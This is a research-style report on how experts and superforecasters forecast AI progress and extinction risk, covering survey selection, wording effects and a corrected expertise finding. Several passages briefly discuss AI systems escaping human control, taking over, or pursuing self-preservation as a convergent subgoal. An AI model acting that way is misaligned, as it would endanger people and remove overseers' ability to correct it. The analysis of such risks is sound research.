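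The choice of questions could also decide which group gets the most weight. Technical questions about training AI systems would probably favour AI researchers, while questions about legislation might favour superforecasters. Organisers would need to agree on the mix of questions before seeing anyone's answers.

Finally, the questions would have to test small probabilities. The classical model scores ranges for quantities, but the XPT's groups disagreed about whether a single event had a 3% or a 0.38% chance. Someone can give good ranges for next year's test scores without being able to tell those two probabilities apart. If the organisers found 100 unrelated events to which one group gave a 3% chance and the other 0.38%, and none of them happened, that result would be 14 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one. With ten events, it would be only 1.3 times as likely.

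## Does forecasting AI meet the conditions for expertise?

Weighting forecasts by skill is useful only if the task lets people become skilled. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala asked whether predicting the arrival of human-level AI was such a task. They went through Shanteau's ten task features and found only one that was clearly favourable: people expect some of these predictions to be wrong. The lack of feedback worried them most. Nobody had built such a machine, so most experts relied on impressions they could not test.

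Armstrong and Sotala also examined 95 dated predictions, which two researchers had collected from statements made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the person gave a range. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like non-expert predictions and past failed ones.

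An analysis of 55 predictions found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

### An error in the spreadsheet

Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala's paper seems to have used a column recording how each person reached their prediction. One possible entry, "expert authority", apparently covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. That entry applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, matching the sizes of the paper's two groups.

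An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Such repeats made up only a little over 10% of the data, but other people were also misclassified. For example, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an expert.

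Both authors agreed that the finding was based on an error, which Sotala (2016) blames on a misunderstanding between them about what the data meant. Grace could find the mistake only because the two had published their data.

Their actual comparison was mostly between expert forecasts given without reasons and all the other forecasts. The two groups' dates looked similar, so giving reasons apparently made little difference to the date a person chose. This didn't surprise Grace, since Kurzweil gave nearly the same date whether or not he mentioned trends in computer hardware.

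Grace did not have time to classify everyone as an expert or a non-expert, but AI Impacts had already sorted an edited version of the data into four groups. These separated researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, from other AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the editing removed duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and some other entries, leaving 65 predictions. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the percentages come from an analysis by Armstrong that Grace published with the correction.

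| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The groups' medians differ by decades, but the groups are very small. The medians since 2000 come from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. The 13% in the fourth row is probably one person out of eight.

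Even a real difference in dates wouldn't show which group was more accurate. AGI researchers may have known something the others didn't, or people who already thought AGI was close may have been more likely to work on it, in which case their early dates reflect who joined the field. AI Impacts also mentions a survey in which computer scientists and other academics had similar views.

### What survives the correction?

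The data no longer support the claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates, or the further conclusion that experts add nothing. That conclusion would have been weak even without the error because, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out, laypeople may get their dates from experts. The two groups would then agree no matter how much the experts knew.

Sotala argues that the paper's overall conclusion still holds because experts disagree widely, many past predictions were wrong, and the psychological research suggests that expertise would be hard to develop. Given this disagreement, many individual dates must be wrong by decades, but AI Impacts notes that the predictions may still be informative as a group.

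The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so any prediction that had come due by then was necessarily wrong. The 15 people who made them were too early, but nobody could yet tell whether those who named later dates were right.

Armstrong still found that every group except "others" tended to put AI about twenty years away. Predictions made after 2000 also put it about as far away as earlier ones did, although the wait should have shortened if everyone was predicting the same event. However, this is a weak test because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

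*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the mistaken comparison two years before it was corrected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, still quotes the original finding as evidence that experts' dates are unreliable. Sarma and colleagues checked their citations against the original sources, but this would not reveal a correction published elsewhere.

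### Four forecasting tasks

Armstrong and Sotala's strongest remaining argument is based on Shanteau's table, but they applied it only to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Other forecasts about AI have different features.

| Task | Regularity | Repetition | Feedback | Can forecasters break it down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI) | Often a steady trend, until scores approach the maximum | Many tests every year | Within a year and usually clear | Yes, into computing power, methods and data |
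| Date of human-level AI | Steady trends in computing power, but an uncertain link to the outcome | Happens once | After years or decades, and open to dispute | Partly, but some of the inputs are very uncertain |
| An AI-caused accident of a stated size | Better for small accidents than for large ones | Frequent if small, rare if large | Fast for small accidents, though the cause may be unclear | Yes, into how much people use AI, how often it fails and how much harm follows |
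| Human extinction caused by AI | No past cases | Cannot repeat | None that anyone could use | Yes, but nobody has tested the most important steps |

Predicting benchmark scores comes closest to the conditions in which weather forecasters learn. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, argues that progress can be regular even when individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. Its examples are computer hardware, genomics, solar energy, and AI's performance at games and computer vision. Experts could use such trends in their forecasts.

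Forecasters would still need to know when a trend is about to end. Sarma and colleagues describe a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A forecaster who extended that trend by a year would have predicted a score of just over 100%, but many of the leading models scored in the high 80s. Companies can also train their models for a particular test, so a forecaster may predict the score correctly without learning much about what the model can do.

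The date of human-level AI is much harder to forecast, partly because people disagree about what would count. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* compares researchers' answers to two survey questions, one about when machines would outperform humans at every task and the other about when they would be able to do every occupation. An occupation can be seen as a complicated task, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they outperform humans at every task. But in the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This inconsistency already shows that at least one of those dates must be badly wrong.

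Feedback may remain unclear even after the event. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in December 2025 that "we built AGIs", but Sarma and colleagues wrote a few months later that AGI had not arrived. A precise definition solves this problem but may make the forecast less useful for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Users gave this a 96% chance, but the question defined it as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think that passing those exams would mean little for policy.

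Forecasters can estimate the date of human-level AI by working out how much computing power it would need and when that much will be affordable. Ajeya Cotra did this by comparing AI with the human brain and other biological systems. According to Sarma and colleagues, Cotra's median date moved from about 2050 in 2020 to about 2040 in 2022, while a model by the research group Epoch AI that does not use biological comparisons gives about 2033. Breaking the problem down shows where forecasters disagree, but it doesn't establish how much computing power is enough.

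These models may also leave out ideas that nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, where enough work and money will solve a problem, from insight, where solving it takes an unexpected idea. People can often predict grind quite well. As an example of insight, they gave the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical problem, and pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such problems. If human-level AI depends on ideas of that kind, its date may be just as hard to predict. And if AI can supply some of those ideas itself, past rates of progress may become a poor guide to future ones.

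Whether forecasts of AI accidents meet the conditions depends on the size of the accident. Narayanan and Kapoor note that car insurers can use records of similar drivers, and that the insurers' estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which records they choose. Companies that use AI widely could learn about small, frequent failures in the same way. Large accidents are too rare for this, so forecasters would have to extrapolate from small ones.

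Suppose AI causes 200 accidents a year that each do at least $1 million of damage. If each tenfold increase in damage makes accidents five times as rare, there will be about 1.6 a year that do at least $1 billion of damage. If it makes them ten times as rare, there will be 0.2. A few years of records could show which pattern is closer to the truth, but only if AI systems and their uses stayed much the same. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small impacts because asteroids don't change from year to year as AI systems do.

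Forecasts of human extinction from AI meet almost none of the conditions. Forecasters have looked for comparable events in the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the two, but the result will be no better than the estimates. Forecasters get some feedback on how capable AI is becoming, but much less on whether people could control a system more capable than any that exists.

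So a person may have real expertise in predicting benchmark scores and none in predicting extinction, which is another example of fractionated expertise.

### What has changed since 2012?

When Armstrong and Sotala wrote *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, most predictions of advanced AI were public statements that nobody scored. In an online discussion of the paper, Armstrong gave the impression that predictors very rarely cited one another and that many were guessing. Such guesses may be fairly independent, which would make averaging them more useful, but people who ignore one another's predictions also miss a chance to find their own mistakes.

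Forecasters now get regular feedback on AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute included short-run questions in the XPT, and in 2025 it began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. The researchers in the 2017 survey expected AI to reach many milestones within a decade, and most of that decade has passed, so their forecasts can be checked. Researchers can use these results to compare how well different groups forecast AI capabilities and to see whether people improve with practice.

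But Sarma and colleagues point out that practice on these questions may not help with the long-run ones. They see no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting how AI will develop. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports the 2023 survey, describes AI researchers as well placed to make educated guesses, but as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting.

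Forecasters have had no useful feedback on extinction. If the risk were spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the XPT experts' median of 3% would imply a 99.84% chance of surviving the first four years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would imply a 99.98% chance. Humanity's survival so far is therefore almost no evidence about which group is right.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

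Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. A government should be able to justify restrictions, such as a ban on the open release of AI models, to the people it restricts. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a well-supported theory, or a record of good judgement. Extinction from AI has no close past cases and no theory comparable to the physics of asteroids, so the forecaster's record is the only one of the three that could justify a probability.

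Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't help either, because scores barely penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. They consider two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

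That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Even 1,000 is a lot, since the Good Judgment Project asked only about 500 questions of any kind, but it isn't impossible. A more serious problem is that someone who judges other rare events well may not judge extinction from AI well. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such a person to a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year.

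They also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Evidence would normally correct such biases, but there is little of it here. If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because they believe research has shown that trained forecasters outperform domain experts. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, as Leech and Yagudin found.

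Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, disagreed in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that probabilities can be useful for policy even when an event is rare or unique. According to a summary posted with the essay, stating probabilities makes it possible to track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. This is a good reason to collect forecasts of capabilities, but it doesn't answer the objection about extinction, because nobody can build up a record of forecasting it.

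A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a more difficult objection, that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event and has no better track record behind it. They reply in advance that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. This is a political principle, and someone could accept it and still think the risk is high.

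Governments can also prepare for an event without agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, and recommend using AGI forecasts to choose which scenarios to plan for. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates. The probability matters more for measures that make sense only if the risk is large, such as halting AI development.

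### Can experts help without predicting dates?

Armstrong and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same lack of feedback. They regard experts' intuitive dates as unreliable but think that experts can still provide useful models and arguments. Others have to take a date on trust if it comes without a model, but with a model they can check the assumptions, change the numbers and see what follows.

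Armstrong and colleagues' main example is Stephen Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems with many different goals would tend to develop some of the same dangerous behaviours. The argument doesn't depend on knowing when such systems will exist. They judged it much better as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. An expert might therefore identify a real danger without being able to say whether its probability is 0.38% or 3%.

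A prediction can have several of the features that Armstrong and colleagues recommend and still fail. In 1955 four leading researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where they expected to make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. They had relevant experience, and they broke the problem into parts. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, argued that the field's early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the Dartmouth proposal should have been the more reliable of the two by any reasonable measure, but Dreyfus turned out to be right. They chose famous cases, so this doesn't show that outsiders usually do better.

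Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical about the arguments themselves. They read the reasons XPT participants gave for their forecasts and found the kind of speculation anyone might produce about superintelligent AI. An argument deserves more weight than that if people can test parts of it on existing AI systems. For example, researchers can check whether today's models show the behaviours Omohundro described, and whether those behaviours become more common as models become more capable. The results wouldn't give a probability of extinction, but they could show, long before 2100, that an expert's reasoning was wrong.

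## Whom do AI surveys count as experts, and how much does the choice change the answer?

The main surveys of expert opinion on AI risk choose their experts in different ways. AI Impacts sends its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to researchers who have published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists in several existential risks together with superforecasters for the XPT, and later drew LEAP's panel from four professions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an older survey that is still useful because it gives separate results for four groups.

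| Survey | Who counts as an expert | Experts who took part | How they joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Anyone who published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022 | 2,778 | Email to every author the organisers could find; 15% replied |
| XPT, 2022 | People with a suitable background in a relevant field | 80 (32 in AI, 15 in long-run risk generally, 12 in biorisk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate) | They applied, and the organisers chose among them |
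| LEAP, from 2025 | Prominent people in four professions | 339 at launch (76 computer scientists, 76 from industry, 68 economists, 119 in policy) | The organisers assembled a panel for repeated surveys |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | People with two years in a relevant role or three research contributions on AI risk and governance | 272 | Invitation, referral or self-nomination |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Participants at certain conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 | Email invitation; 31% replied |

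Only people with a recent publication at one of six venues can take part in the ESPAI, so a doctoral student with one accepted paper is eligible but the head of safety at an AI company may not be. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years. In the XPT, 48 of the 80 experts specialised in something other than AI. LEAP's largest group works on policy, at organisations such as RAND and the Brookings Institution. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

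AI Impacts ran the ESPAI again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, still described the results as "coming soon". The figures below are therefore from 2023 or earlier.

### The researchers who don't reply

The ESPAI's organisers have little opportunity to favour people who agree with them, because they invite everyone who meets a fixed criterion. In 2023 they emailed researchers at 18,459 working addresses and paid respondents $50 each, but 85% of the researchers didn't answer.

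*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, using public information about them. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar pattern in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which covered authors from two of the same conferences. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much researchers publish and how often others cite it.

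These gaps probably don't affect the ESPAI's risk estimates much. The median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% in both academia and industry. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

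A difference in response rates between worried and unworried researchers would matter more. Suppose the survey received replies from 17.4% of the researchers who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and from 12.6% of the others. The first group would then make up 58% of respondents but half of all researchers. If the difference were any larger, the median for all researchers would fall below 5%. The organisers can't rule this out by comparing the jobs and citations of respondents and non-respondents, because non-respondents' opinions aren't on public record.

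AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that worried researchers produced the result. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey because of a long-standing fear of AI.

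This is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't create the 5% figure, but weaker evidence about researchers who ignored the survey because they find speculation about advanced AI pointless. In 2024 the organisers gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said one reason was to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

### Invitations, volunteers and self-rated experts

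The XPT's organisers contacted university departments, research laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts then reviewed the applicants' publications and work histories, and a third person resolved their disagreements.

A review like this can exclude people who know too little, but it can't add sceptics who never applied. About 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Few people would choose that work if they thought the risks were negligible, so selecting people for their experience with existential risk also tends to select people who were already worried about it.

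LEAP depends less on volunteers who care about extinction and more on its organisers' judgement of who is prominent. The organisers also decided how many people to include from each profession, though this mix seems to have had little effect on LEAP's early forecasts of AI progress. When the institute compared the professions in pairs, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. But these questions weren't about catastrophe, and groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences reliably.

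The Delphi study relied more on volunteers. Saeri and colleagues traced 826 people who had been invited directly or nominated by a colleague, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Participants also decided which of 24 AI risks they knew enough about to rate, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

Letting respondents choose their own subjects avoids asking a cybersecurity specialist about unemployment. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, especially about the risks they specialise in. Burgman and colleagues also found in their workshops that self-rated expertise is a doubtful guide to accuracy.

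### How the organisers' own conferences raised an average

Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
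| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The participants in the first two rows had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking. They made up 36% of the people invited but 68% of those who replied. The average for all respondents was 18%, but it would be about 12% if each group were weighted by the number of people invited.

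The groups also disagreed about what would happen before any catastrophe. Participants in the conferences on general intelligence gave a median 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of matching them, while the most-cited authors gave 50%.

### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of one by 2100 from any cause, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9% and 1%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median was 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters.

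*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* breaks down the XPT's forecasts of AI-caused extinction by type of expert. The intervals below show the uncertainty in each group's median. They are wider when the group is small or its members disagree widely.

| Group | Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
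| Nuclear and biorisk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| Experts in existential risk generally | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The choice of group mattered more for extinction than for catastrophe. The experts' median was about twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe from any cause and six times theirs for extinction. For extinction from AI, the AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. But the AI experts' interval is wide enough to overlap with the superforecasters', so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

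Knowledge of AI can't fully explain the gap, because the nuclear and biorisk experts also gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters. Nearly all these experts worked on large-scale dangers, so the gap may reflect what that work taught them or who chooses to do it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on short-run questions.

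### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

LEAP's experts and superforecasters were much closer together on AI harm. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event before the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Members of the public gave 35%.

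The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. Both groups most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The public's figure may be lower partly because the public expects less of the technology. In LEAP's first three waves, the public predicted less AI progress than experts did in 71% of cases.

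The Delphi study's experts were more pessimistic about the next few years. They gave a mean probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations took no extra precautions. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. LEAP's experts thought that if their smaller event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Combined with their 62%, that implies a roughly 16% chance of any AI-caused event of that size by 2031.

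The Delphi study relied more on volunteers, which could explain part of this difference. But its definition of catastrophe also included harms such as a global collapse of democracy, which LEAP's question did not include. And it reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians.

### Why can't LEAP and the XPT be compared directly?

Experts and superforecasters may still disagree about extinction despite the LEAP results, because fifty deaths is a very different outcome from the end of humanity. Suppose two groups both give a major AI accident a 65% chance, but one thinks 1 in 20 such accidents would lead to extinction and the other thinks 1 in 200 would. Their probabilities of extinction by this route would be 3.25% and about 0.33%, a tenfold gap.

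LEAP's experts include economists and many policy specialists, while most of the XPT's experts studied particular threats to humanity. The XPT's participants also spent months trying to persuade one another, and they finished in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. LEAP's forecasters had seen over three more years of rapid AI progress. Any change in the forecasts could therefore reflect the different experts, the different procedure or the progress in AI between the two surveys.

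One LEAP question used the XPT's definition of catastrophe. The median LEAP expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause one by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% without assuming a rate of progress. LEAP's broader panel might be less worried, but a direct comparison would require a LEAP forecast that doesn't assume a rate of progress either.

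In an earlier LEAP survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would later say that the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario. This figure is not the probability of that scenario, because someone could be almost certain that it won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to choose it. The institute corrected its description of the result after readers pointed this out.

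The scenarios suggest that groups might disagree about risk partly because they expect different rates of AI progress. The median expert's forecast was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, which is not far short of the eightfold gap in the XPT. Two groups could therefore agree on how dangerous rapid progress would be and still give very different forecasts if only one of them expected it.

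### Does the group matter more than the wording?

The ESPAI randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, which makes it possible to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the group. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another asked for the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way this could happen, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet in 2023 the median was 5% for the first version and 10% for the second. A third version, which limited the first to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%.

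Differences between groups of AI researchers were about as large. The median was 10% among people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

The evidence is less clear on how thinking about AI's social impacts affects the answer. One table in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* indicates that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about these impacts gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Another table gives a median of 5% for respondents who had thought more about them. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same people, because a median of 5% means that at least half answered 5% or less.

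Surveys that select experts in similar ways can also produce different results. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the ESPAI's 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, but 2% in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey. Medians can be misleading because people tend to choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 2%, while a larger one can leave it unchanged. Between 2022 and 2023, the ESPAI's median stayed at 5% while its mean fell from 14% to 9%.

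Among AI researchers, changing a question's wording can shift estimates as much as changing which researchers answer, but both effects are smaller than the XPT's gap between AI experts and superforecasters. The surveys' headline figures also cover different outcomes, since the ESPAI's 5% includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while the XPT's 3% includes only extinction or near-extinction. AI Impacts accepts that literal extinction may account for only a small part of its respondents' 5%.

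The largest known effect on estimates comes from how people are asked to answer. The XPT's researchers gave some college-educated members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way, a far larger gap than any between groups of experts.

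AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers would be affected as strongly. It knows of only one study that found the effect, and someone who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a reasonable argument against a millionfold error, but a much smaller error could still matter. If experts who are used to percentages answered 3% when they would have answered 1 in 200 in odds, the answer format would explain most of their gap with the superforecasters. Survey organisers could test this by randomly assigning members of both groups to answer in percentages or in odds.

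## What does each kind of expert know about AI risk?

No profession studies everything that would have to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe. A virologist may know how hard it is to start a pandemic deliberately but not whether next year's AI will make it easier. An AI researcher is more likely to know what next year's AI can do, but may know nothing about viruses. It therefore helps to split the question into parts and ask who knows about each one.

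| Part of the question | Who has relevant training | Who gets feedback |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI capabilities grow? | Machine-learning researchers, including company staff | Anyone who forecasts test results, though company staff see them first |
| Will training produce systems that do what their developers intend? | AI safety researchers and other machine-learning researchers | People who experiment on existing systems, but nobody for much more capable ones |
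| How will companies and governments respond? | Political scientists, economists, lawyers and company leaders | Superforecasters and others who forecast laws and policies a year or two ahead |
| How could AI kill people on a huge scale? | Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear weapons | Security specialists for ordinary attacks, and almost nobody for the largest |

Experts can get poor feedback even where harmful events are common. Cybersecurity specialists see many attacks, but the databases they use to track software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI played a part (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will also get harder to know how much damage they would have done without it.

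The answer to one part can depend on the answer to another. In a 2025 Scientific American article, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, described working with an engineer and a mathematician on the fourth part alone. They asked whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try. They concluded that human extinction would be very hard to cause, though they didn't rule it out. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it, as past genocides have shown, and that an AI in control would not need to hurry. A biologist's estimate of how hard it is to spread a pathogen assumes that hospitals and governments are trying to stop it, so the estimate may be no use if they have already lost control.

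### Is an expert on AI an expert on extinction?

Machine-learning researchers know how people build AI systems, which matters most for the first two parts. They are also better placed than outsiders to tell a real advance from an impressive demonstration. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an organiser of the XPT, explains the case for trusting these researchers. Superforecasters proved their accuracy on ordinary political questions in ordinary times, but if AI is now changing very fast, perhaps only people working at the frontier can understand where it is going.

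But much of what would decide whether AI causes extinction lies outside machine learning. On a 2017 Future of Life Institute podcast, *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch warned that an expert in AI is not necessarily an expert in reasoning about human extinction. Critch thought that nobody could claim expertise in an extinction risk without having spent an hour working through scenarios on paper, and knew very few people who had thought about the subject for even 30 minutes at a stretch. A few minutes of thought can be enough to correct some mistakes, such as the impression from films that asteroids are a serious threat. Critch gave a 99.99% chance that no asteroid would wipe out humanity this century, because asteroids follow the same rules as in past centuries.

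Critch is right that a job title doesn't show whether someone has thought the question through. An engineer who improves image recognition may never have considered how an army would respond to an out-of-control AI system. But an hour of thought isn't much, and longer thought doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Without feedback, someone who spends a week thinking about an AI takeover may only end up with a more detailed story.

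Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, agreed with Critch and called subject knowledge "somewhat necessary, but far from sufficient" for accurate forecasts. Aguirre knows a lot about black holes, but he expected that someone who knew no physics and had studied how citations grow would better predict how many citations a paper about them would get. An AI researcher who estimates the probability of extinction is in a similar position, because the answer depends partly on politics and war.

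### Does learning about AI safety make people more worried?

AI safety researchers study whether systems do what their developers intend, and many have also thought about how a failure could lead to catastrophe. If their arguments are good, people who haven't heard them are missing important evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines how many AI experts know these arguments and whether those who do are more concerned.

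Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Another 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. All reported at least a little knowledge of machine learning algorithms, and the table shows their ratings for the other seven concepts.

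| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing how variables depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
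| Scalable oversight | Ways of supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
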